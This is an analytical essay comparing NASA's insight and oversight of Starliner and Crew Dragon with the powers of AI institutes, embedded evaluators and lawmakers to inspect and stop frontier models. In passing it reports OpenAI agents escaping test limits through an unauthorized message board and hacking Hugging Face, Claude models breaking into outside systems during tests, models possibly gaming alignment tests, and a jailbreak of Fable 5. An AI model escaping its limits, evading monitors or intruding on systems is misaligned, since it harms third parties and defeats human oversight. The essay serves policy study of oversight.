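The first of these underlies Isaacman's complaint that insight versus oversight "was not applied consistently". The letter does not explain the phrase. One plausible reading is that NASA's staff were sometimes unsure whether they were there to watch Boeing's work or to approve it. The investigators found that decision-making authority was also unclear during the flight, with overlapping roles for the crew program, the station program and Boeing.

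In a passage Zimmerman quotes, the investigators also objected to NASA "accepting a development vehicle as a service". NASA had bought flights on Starliner as if it were an existing product, although Boeing was still working out how to build it. The reviewers of the Antares accident had given a similar warning in 2015.

The findings deserve some caution. Interviews about a humiliating episode tend to produce tidy explanations, and people remember their doubts better after events have confirmed them. The team also named organizational causes before engineers had settled the technical cause of the thruster failures. But Boeing did not dispute the findings in its statement to NASASpaceflight (2026), and NASA had little to gain by taking so much of the blame. Isaacman had made two private flights on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, as SpacePolicyOnline noted, but he became administrator only after the team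 had completed its report.

### The Inspector General's findings

In a separate audit published on June 30, 2026, NASA's inspector general traced part of the trouble to NASA's trust in Boeing. The inspector general found that NASA was "initially overconfident" and accepted unrealistic schedules because Boeing had long experience in spaceflight and was using components that had flown before.

The auditors also found that NASA did not use its contractual right to limited data from Boeing's flight simulator, where crews trained. As a result, NASA never fully analyzed the failures that occurred in the simulations. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that the data would likely have helped with crew safety before launch, though no published evidence suggests that the data would have revealed the thruster problem. NASA accepted a recommendation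 to give its own staff access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes.

NASA then took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. The inspector general blamed ambiguous rules, while Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision. Both explanations can be true, since vague rules make it easier to choose the convenient answer. But the rules were fairly clear about money. A Type A mishap is one that costs at least $2 million, or involves the loss of a crewed vehicle or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, and the Starliner flight cost NASA about $200 million.

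The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued in December 2025 that promptly declaring a mishap after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide how the crew came home. A declared mishap also goes into NASA's records, where engineers on later programs can find it. Isaacman added that the Type A classification did not mean the flight was as serious as the loss of Challenger or Columbia. NASA had recently given the same classification to a research aircraft that landed with its wheels up.

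### Crew Dragon under the same contract

SpaceX and Boeing had both promised a certified vehicle by 2017, and SpaceX was three years late. By June 2026, Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions to the station for NASA. NASA had also paid SpaceX an extra $17 million to bring forward flights it had meant for Starliner.

On April 20, 2019, a Crew Dragon capsule that had returned from an uncrewed trip to the station the month before exploded on a test stand at Cape Canaveral. SpaceX had been about to fire the engines that would carry a crew away from a failing rocket. Nobody was hurt. SpaceX led the investigation, with NASA officials on the team, and announced its preliminary findings that July. Liquid oxidizer had leaked into the helium lines. When the system came up to pressure, the helium drove the liquid into a titanium valve at high speed and the valve caught fire. SpaceX replaced valves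 of this kind with disks that stay sealed until high pressure bursts them.

The explosion delayed SpaceX by only three or four months, company president Gwynne Shotwell told Spaceflight Now in December 2019, according to a reader's summary of the interview in the comments under Zimmerman's post. Parachute problems caused a much longer delay, of up to 18 months. Both companies had used an assumption about parachute loads that NASA had carried over from Apollo. "We were just following their standard," Shotwell said, but the actual loads turned out to be different.

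This is a second-hand account from a company executive, but it fits with the extra parachute tests that NASA was already funding at both companies in 2018. NASA was closely involved in solving the problem. If Shotwell is right, it had also helped cause the problem by passing the same mistake to two companies that were supposed to back each other up.

NASA shaped Dragon in other ways, so Dragon does not show what a company can do when the government leaves it alone. Shotwell attributed some of the delay to two large changes that came from NASA's requirements. SpaceX gave up its plan to land the capsule on rocket engines because certifying that kind of landing would have taken too much time and money, and the company cut the number of seats from seven to four. NASA had also refused to accept cracks in the Falcon 9's turbines.

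By April 2018, NASA had approved a much smaller share of SpaceX's second-phase hazard reports than of Boeing's. NASA may have examined SpaceX more skeptically, or Boeing may only have finished its paperwork sooner. The gap is consistent with the inspector general's finding of overconfidence, and it shows that early approvals did not predict which spacecraft would do better.

### Weighing the explanations

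The problems on the crewed flight differ in how much NASA knew beforehand.

| Problem | What NASA knew before launch | What NASA could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Service module thrusters overheating | There was a risk, and thrusters had failed on both earlier flights | Refuse to launch until Boeing had qualified them for the heat |
| Too little backup for the deorbit burn | Nothing until shortly before launch | Find the flaw in the design years earlier and reject it |
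| Helium leaks | Leaks had already appeared | Delay the launch to replace the seals |
| Failures in the flight simulator | Too little to analyze them fully | Use its right to the data |
| Corrosion in a crew module thruster | Apparently nothing | Little, without better testing or inspection |

Too little insight explains the deorbit flaw and perhaps the corrosion, but only partly explains the thruster failures. NASA had been warned about the thrusters but lacked the data to tell how serious the problem was. The main uncertainty is whether better data would have changed the decision to launch. NASA's later refusal to bring the crew home on Starliner, once the evidence was alarming enough, suggests that it might have. But NASA had not insisted on proper qualification of the thrusters even after they failed on two flights.

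NASA's lack of authority works best as an explanation for the early years. Under the Space Act Agreements, Boeing may not have heard NASA's objections, and it could leave them unresolved if it did. Some weaknesses probably entered the design then. But by the time Starliner carried a crew in 2024, NASA had been able to reject hazard reports for almost ten years, so a lack of authority cannot explain why the weaknesses were still there.

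Zimmerman blames Boeing, arguing that freedom cannot have been the problem because NASA gave SpaceX the same freedom and got a good spacecraft. On this view, more supervision would punish good companies for Boeing's failings and might drive the best of them away. Zimmerman thinks NASA should instead learn from Starliner as a buyer and stop buying from Boeing.

The comparison with SpaceX is persuasive, and the investigators' second root cause supports it. A competent propulsion team would have dealt with thrusters that ran too hot, whatever NASA did. But the advice to buy from good companies is hard to follow. NASA thought it was doing so in 2014, when Boeing had decades of experience and SpaceX had never carried a person, and it paid Boeing $1.6 billion more than SpaceX. A customer who relies on reputation can discover a mistake only by using the product, which in this case meant putting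 two people aboard. Zimmerman accepts that NASA must try companies for a while to learn which are good. To do that without risking a crew, NASA needs to know a good deal about how each company works.

Boeing's incentives probably made things worse. The company had absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs by 2025 and would normally have had to pay for any further tests itself. That gave it a strong reason to believe the thrusters were good enough.

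The wish to keep two suppliers best explains why NASA did not use its powers. Witnesses told the investigators that managers in the program could succeed only if Starliner launched. A manager in that position can have complete information and full authority and still approve the flight. Of the five explanations, more data and approval rights would do least to fix this one.

NASA still has a stake in Starliner's success. In September 2026, it announced that it would buy a fifth and sixth Starliner flight and help certify a new rocket to launch the capsule, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). The extra upgrades and the rocket certification will cost NASA another $359 million, according to ABC News's *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). Three months earlier, the inspector general had questioned $127.9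 million in payments to Boeing for flights that might never happen, and NASA had agreed to hold back payments until it certified the capsule. NASA does have good reasons to want a second spacecraft, as Starliner's return without its crew showed. This time, NASA has said that it will fly no crew until Boeing has corrected the causes of the failures and fully qualified the propulsion system. That condition will be tested if the work is unfinished as the planned 2028 launch approaches.

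### Failures under light and heavy supervision

Five American rocket launches failed within ten months in 1998 and 1999, after the government had cut its technical involvement. These failures suggest that Starliner might have fared better under closer government control.

Bad luck could account for some of this. If such rockets normally failed once in 20 launches, the chance of five or more failures in that period's 25 launches would be under 1 percent. If they normally failed once in ten, it would be about 10 percent. Both figures make luck look like a less likely explanation than it is, because people picked out those ten months after seeing how bad they were. Still, the Starliner investigators' criticism of NASA's hands-off start is consistent with the findings of the official review in 1999.

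The Space Shuttle is evidence on the other side. NASA had full control of it and inspected it heavily after losing Challenger, but lost Columbia anyway. Before both accidents, people in the organization knew of a danger, but those who could have acted on it either did not hear about it or were not persuaded.

A supporter of heavy oversight could reply that the Shuttle was an exceptionally difficult machine and might have failed more often with less supervision. This can't be tested, because NASA never ran the Shuttle with light supervision. But the two Shuttle losses resemble the Starliner case in ways that have little to do with contracts. Investigators found schedule pressure in all three cases, and people with doubts struggled to be heard in each.

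This is a problem for Isaacman's proposed remedy. Hiring more engineers and giving them a more hands-on role should help NASA find flaws like the missing backup for the deorbit burn. It would help less with the thrusters, where someone needed to stop a program that had been close to launching for years. Independent technical authorities exist to do that, but they had a role in commercial crew too and the launch still went ahead.

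### What two spacecraft can prove

Crew Dragon shows that a company can design and own a spacecraft that NASA certifies and then uses for years. Starliner shows that NASA can have extensive rights to see and approve the company's work and still send up a crew on a vehicle with a known, unresolved fault. Together, the two cases refute the claims that this kind of contract always works or never does.

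Two cases cannot show how often the model works. The companies also differed in many ways besides their contracts with NASA. SpaceX had been flying a cargo version of Dragon since 2012, so it had already found many of its mistakes without risking anyone's life. According to the investigators, Boeing did not supervise its subcontractors well enough. NASA's attitude to the two companies may also have differed. With only two companies to compare, no analysis can separate the effects of these differences.

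Dragon's successes don't prove that it is especially safe either. NASA lost two of the Shuttle's 135 flights, or about one in 68. A spacecraft that dangerous would have an 84 percent chance of completing 12 missions without a disaster. NASA's requirement for commercial crew is four times stricter than the Shuttle's record, and Dragon would have to fly hundreds of times before its record alone could show that it met the requirement.

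## What state AI institutes may see and decide today

NASA can reject a company's evidence under its crew contracts, but neither the British nor the American AI institute can. The institutes test models with developers' permission and can tell developers what worries them. Other public bodies can order changes to a model or take it off the market. The United States government did so in 2026, for reasons that did not come from its institute's tests.

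### What the institutes get to see

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post from the British AI Security Institute's first year, lists what an outside tester needs. Besides the version that the developer plans to release, testers want a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They also want to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to do so, and a determined user may get past the refusal. The institute also asks for regular talks with the developer's own testers and for their results. Developers may not have given the institute everything on this list. The list does not include access to the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer, which private evaluators now often get to read.

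The quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. It can take several weeks to have experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or to study whether it makes novices better at harmful tasks. The institute prepares its tests and drafts its reports before a model arrives. But the developer chooses when to hand over the model and when to release it, and so largely decides how thorough the testing can be.

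A developer can also refuse to submit a model for testing. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The relationship continued, and the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was new that November, according to its own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). On December 3 the government told Parliament in a written answer, published as Reed and Elmore (2026), *USA*, that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That can be true even if the institute occasionally misses a model.

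CAISI's position is similar. Developers submit models voluntarily and can stop whenever they like, as Sexton (2026) complains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, OpenAI asks Congress to make the institute permanent, let it hire faster and give it access to classified computers, which suggests that CAISI lacks these now. The two institutes can also share work, and had run several joint tests by November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*.

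Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that most private firms don't have, but they are less able to see how a company builds and uses its models before release. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Testers who receive only the finished model learn little about how the company uses it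 internally or what precautions it takes.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Private evaluators have begun to get this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

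Anthropic does not pay METR for this. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and its funders include the British institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

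Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair about access, but bank examiners have legal authority and the bank cannot dismiss them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee level" access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

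Two of the assessors have described their terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors |
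| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and documents | Limited by agreed rules, but covers training, testing and internal use |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

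Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. If their most worrying finding concerns an unreleased model, they will report it to the board committee but not to the public. This is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use.

Transluce's terms are still better than METR's were a few months earlier. For its June review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from the restrictions it accepted.

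### A report with most of the evidence removed

The first big test of access without freedom to publish came on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that using AI in the research caused most of the speed-up.

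METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact "any non-public information", a much broader category than those it had described in October. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

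METR's access had already proved useful. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

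The public wording was therefore accurate, but it made the speed-up sound further below two than the private figures did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

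The redactions soon became a political issue in Britain. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that Parliament could keep the report confidential and asked for a copy by December 11.

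Anthropic's worry about competitors explains why it would not publish the evidence, but is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a committee that promises secrecy. The government at least had the full version of NASA's redacted Starliner report. Neither letter mentions any government body that has the full METR report.

Companies do not always redact heavily. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in that report, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because the report was about whether models might act against their developers' wishes, while the later one was about how fast a company can improve its models, which its rivals would very much want to know.

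### Comments, and who has to answer them

The British institute tests models that developers submit voluntarily. It reports its findings to developers before release so that they can strengthen their safeguards, but it has no power to make them respond. CAISI is in the same position.

Comments can still have an effect, especially public ones. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. Similarly, on November 10, five days after METR suggested that the July models might have crossed the warning threshold, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But the company based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It accepted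 something close to METR's conclusion but not METR's reason for it, and nobody could require the company to explain the difference.

State institutes have less opportunity to apply public pressure. Ilott and Leung explain that the British institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A developer that ignores a secret warning about biological weapons therefore risks its relationship with the government, but not immediate public embarrassment.

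OpenAI's blueprint would add a requirement that developers publish the findings of CAISI's evaluations and explain how they responded. Developers could still reject CAISI's advice, but they would have to give their reasons, much as Kennedy wanted NASA's contractors to do.

### No safety certificates

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the British institute's tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. It explained elsewhere that the science was "too nascent" for certification.

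The position seems to be the same at the end of 2026. Anthropic declined a test in September, which it could not simply have done if it had needed a certificate, and in its December answer the government mentioned testing but no approval. Ilott and Leung also reported a plan to set out the institute's role in law. Almost two years later, in a letter published as House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough. The chair also asked what rules there were for reporting an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

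Three American states have gone further than Britain in making disclosure compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
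- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

These requirements give the states a right to see some information, and Illinois will have auditors look more closely. None of the requirements makes a developer wait for a state's approval before releasing a model. Even a good audit may miss a dangerous model if it only checks whether the developer followed its own framework, because the framework may be inadequate.

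The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the AI Office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

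The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a general-purpose model before release. The Office can learn about a model and stop it, but the developer decides when to first release it. The Office's legal powers also don't give it technical knowledge. It gets technical assistance from METR, which depends on developers' goodwill for much of its own access.

### Stopping a model without testing it

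The most drastic restriction of 2026 was a US export control directive, issued on June 12 against Anthropic's Fable 5, that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

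Sexton suspects favoritism because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. The evidence is weak, since the comparison Sexton cites is about coding, and two models that code equally well may not be equally easy to misuse. But without a published reason for the order, outsiders cannot tell whether it was fair.

CAISI had been studying models but had no power to stop them. In June, officials outside that process ordered one stopped. This was hardly oversight by NASA's 2006 definition, because the officials acted without insight. An official who can act only on a tip from another company may shut down a safe model or leave a dangerous one alone.

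The government can also refuse to use a model, as any customer can. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That dispute was about who controls the model's use and had little to do with the institutes' tests. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, which would give developers that want government business a stronger reason to cooperate with CAISI.

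### Should review before release be compulsory?

Sexton wants American law to require an independent safety review of every new frontier model before its release. A model that failed would stay off the market, though any block would be temporary and reversible where possible. CAISI could do the review, or the government could license private auditors called independent verification organizations. Either way, Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year.

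The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The developers would also pay the auditors, who might become reluctant to upset them.

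OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models but give CAISI no power to block their release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty. The deadline protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but it also means a shortage of government staff would work in the developer's favor, which is a serious weakness while CAISI has so little money. Boeing and SpaceX still needed NASA's approval to fly a crew, even when NASA had a backlog of closure notices.

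Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Under the bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

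These proposals differ most in who must prove what. Sexton's review would keep a model off the market until an independent reviewer judged it safe, while Anthropic's bill would allow its release unless the government could prove it dangerous. The burden of proof mattered in the same way in the argument over Starliner's return. If a court insisted that a catastrophe be "imminent", the government's task would be even harder, because many of the risks that evaluators measure depend on what a future user might do.

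Compulsory review could also do harm. Developers release new models every few months, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. OpenAI worries that reviews could discourage companies from releasing improvements gradually and learning from each release. Sexton admits that giving the executive branch formal control over releases could also lead to political interference, with more orders like the one against Fable 5, but argues that the government already has a veto in practice and should have rules for using it. That argument is persuasive only if the new law also limits the government's existing powers. Otherwise, a president who lost a dispute under the review process could use export controls again.

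The science of evaluation may also not be ready. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that evaluators lack common technical standards and that their results can be hard to compare. It argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would face any compulsory review, but the British institute had the same doubts about certification.

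Those doubts are a stronger argument against certifying models as safe than against giving officials the power to stop one. Testers may be able to show that a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, even if they could never show that it won't help anyone do so. They could therefore identify some dangerous models before they could honestly certify any as safe. Testers would still need to see enough of the model, and officials would need to be willing to act on the findings.

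### The six rights at the end of 2026

| Right | UK institute | CAISI | EU AI Office | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To see | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | By law | By contract; broadest for METR at Anthropic |
| To comment | Yes, often privately | Yes | Yes | Yes, publicly but with redactions |
| To require an answer | No | No | Can demand information | No |
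| To approve | No | No | No approval before release | No |
| To direct | No | No; other officials have used export controls | The Commission can require safeguards or withdrawal | No |
| To refuse use | Left to government buyers | Left to government buyers | Not as a customer | No |

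## Which NASA practices could carry over to AI institutes

Under its Space Act Agreements, NASA had little more power over a design than the AI institutes now have over a model. It later developed practices that made its access more useful and its comments harder to ignore. Six of these practices have a recognizable counterpart in AI, though some exist only at private evaluators. An institute could adopt any of the six without certifying that a model is safe.

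### Access to suppliers and problem reports

NASA's Government Insight clause gave the agency's engineers access to the companies' own data, but the engineers still had limited insight into suppliers and could not be sure of seeing every problem report.

AI developers have suppliers too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. An institute with access only to Anthropic might never have looked at the partner's setup. The institute's agreement would have to require the developer to include the same access rights in its supplier contracts, as NASA's launch contracts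 do.

A developer's closest equivalent to a problem-reporting database is its store of transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there, from January. METR's request therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had read the files.

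Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An institute could not read that much, so it would need staff who know what to search for and the right to run its own searches on the developer's computers. Otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's model to pick out the transcripts that matter.

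Reading even one unpublished document can change an evaluator's judgment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or behavior contrary to their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic has since given METR. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

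The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That conclusion is less likely to hold for the next model, which will probably be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not remove anything from it. One fairly light review can't show how often access to internal material would change a judgment. It does show that an institute could learn something important without having staff based at the company.

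Developers can object that secrets given to a government may leak. The worry is serious because an office holding the secrets of several developers would attract spies, and its officials might later go to work for a rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It also calls for waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. These precautions would not remove the risk, but developers already accept a similar one when they open their files to financial auditors or possible buyers.

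### Staff inside the company, decisions outside it

NASA's embedded teams advised the company's engineers and reported to a board, which made the decisions. METR's team at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI closely resemble those embedded teams, but they have no equivalent of the board. METR can publish its concerns, but no official has to make a decision in response.

An institute would need workspace at the developer's offices, permission to talk to the developer's staff directly, and an official outside the institute's team to receive its reports. The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary of Commerce receive reports of imminent risks. Without a new law, the official could still warn ministers or advise other departments not to use a model.

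The institute would also need more people than the six METR has sent to Anthropic. At the ratios in Hale and Bauer's figures for commercial cargo, a developer with 4,000 employees would have between 50 and 200 civil servants following its work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because its evaluators are too few and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take back any authority they have. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

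Separating advice from decisions partly solves this problem. If someone else decides, an evaluator who has grown fond of the developer's staff cannot approve a model, but can still leave a concern out of the report. An institute could also rotate its evaluators and pay them from public funds. Anthropic already accepts part of the principle, and says in its update on evaluators that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The shortage of people is harder to fix, at least on CAISI's small budget, and no staffing rule can stop a developer from withdrawing access that it gave voluntarily.

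### Hazard reports and safety cases

Hazard reports let NASA's board reject specific flaws, such as a missing control or a weak verification. The counterpart in AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to one. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, several divided into smaller ones, and contains most of the parts of a hazard report.

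| Part of a hazard report | Counterpart in Anthropic's report |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Catastrophic harm from a misaligned model |
| Causes | Specific pathways to that harm |
| Controls | Monitoring, isolated computing environments, reviews of changes to code |
| Verifications | Evaluations of the monitoring |

Anthropic's format is better than NASA's in one respect, because Claim 7 explicitly says that the company's threat modeling, its account of the ways things could go wrong, is sufficient. A reviewer can challenge that claim directly. In the thruster seal example, nobody had to state that the list of causes was complete, so nobody had to defend it.

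Other claims are harder to check than those in a report about valves. Mullen could calculate whether a leak test was sensitive enough to meet NASA's limit. But a reviewer has no measurement to use against Anthropic's arguments that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" and that training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced any.

Reviewers can still find mistakes. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a no. The survey was also too small to show much, and the argument overlooked that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. NASA's board could have deferred a report like this until the company supplied better evidence,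 but Anthropic had already released the model.

To adopt the practice, an institute would have to publish a standard format that makes a missing verification easy to spot, and hire people who know each danger well enough to notice a missing cause. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors that such reviewers look for, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also warns that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what the developer is running. Tying each control to a verification partly addresses this problem.

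Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, would prefer outsiders to investigate the open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

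The objection seems right for misalignment. A form with a box for every verification could make guesswork look like engineering, though an entry of "none exists" would at least show an institute where research is needed. The objection is weaker for safeguards against misuse, where the control may be specific software that a tester can try to bypass. Publishing the evidence is also less suitable for these safeguards, since a detailed account of how someone bypassed one would help others do the same.

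### Choosing what to check

In its first year, the British AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, an approach close to NASA's risk-based assurance. Automated tests come first and cover many subjects. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff add manual work, such as inventing new attacks on the safeguards. If there is a large jump in ability, or the manual work produces a worrying result, the institute brings in full teams of experts and sometimes studies how much the model helps people.

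NASA's procedure starts by estimating how likely a control is to fail, before anyone has tested it. The institute starts with test results, so if an automated test misses a danger, the closer examination that might have found it doesn't happen. The institute lists this problem among its open questions. To rank controls as NASA does, the institute would need a list of them from the developer and some record of how well the developer's earlier safeguards had worked.

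### A claim about biological weapons

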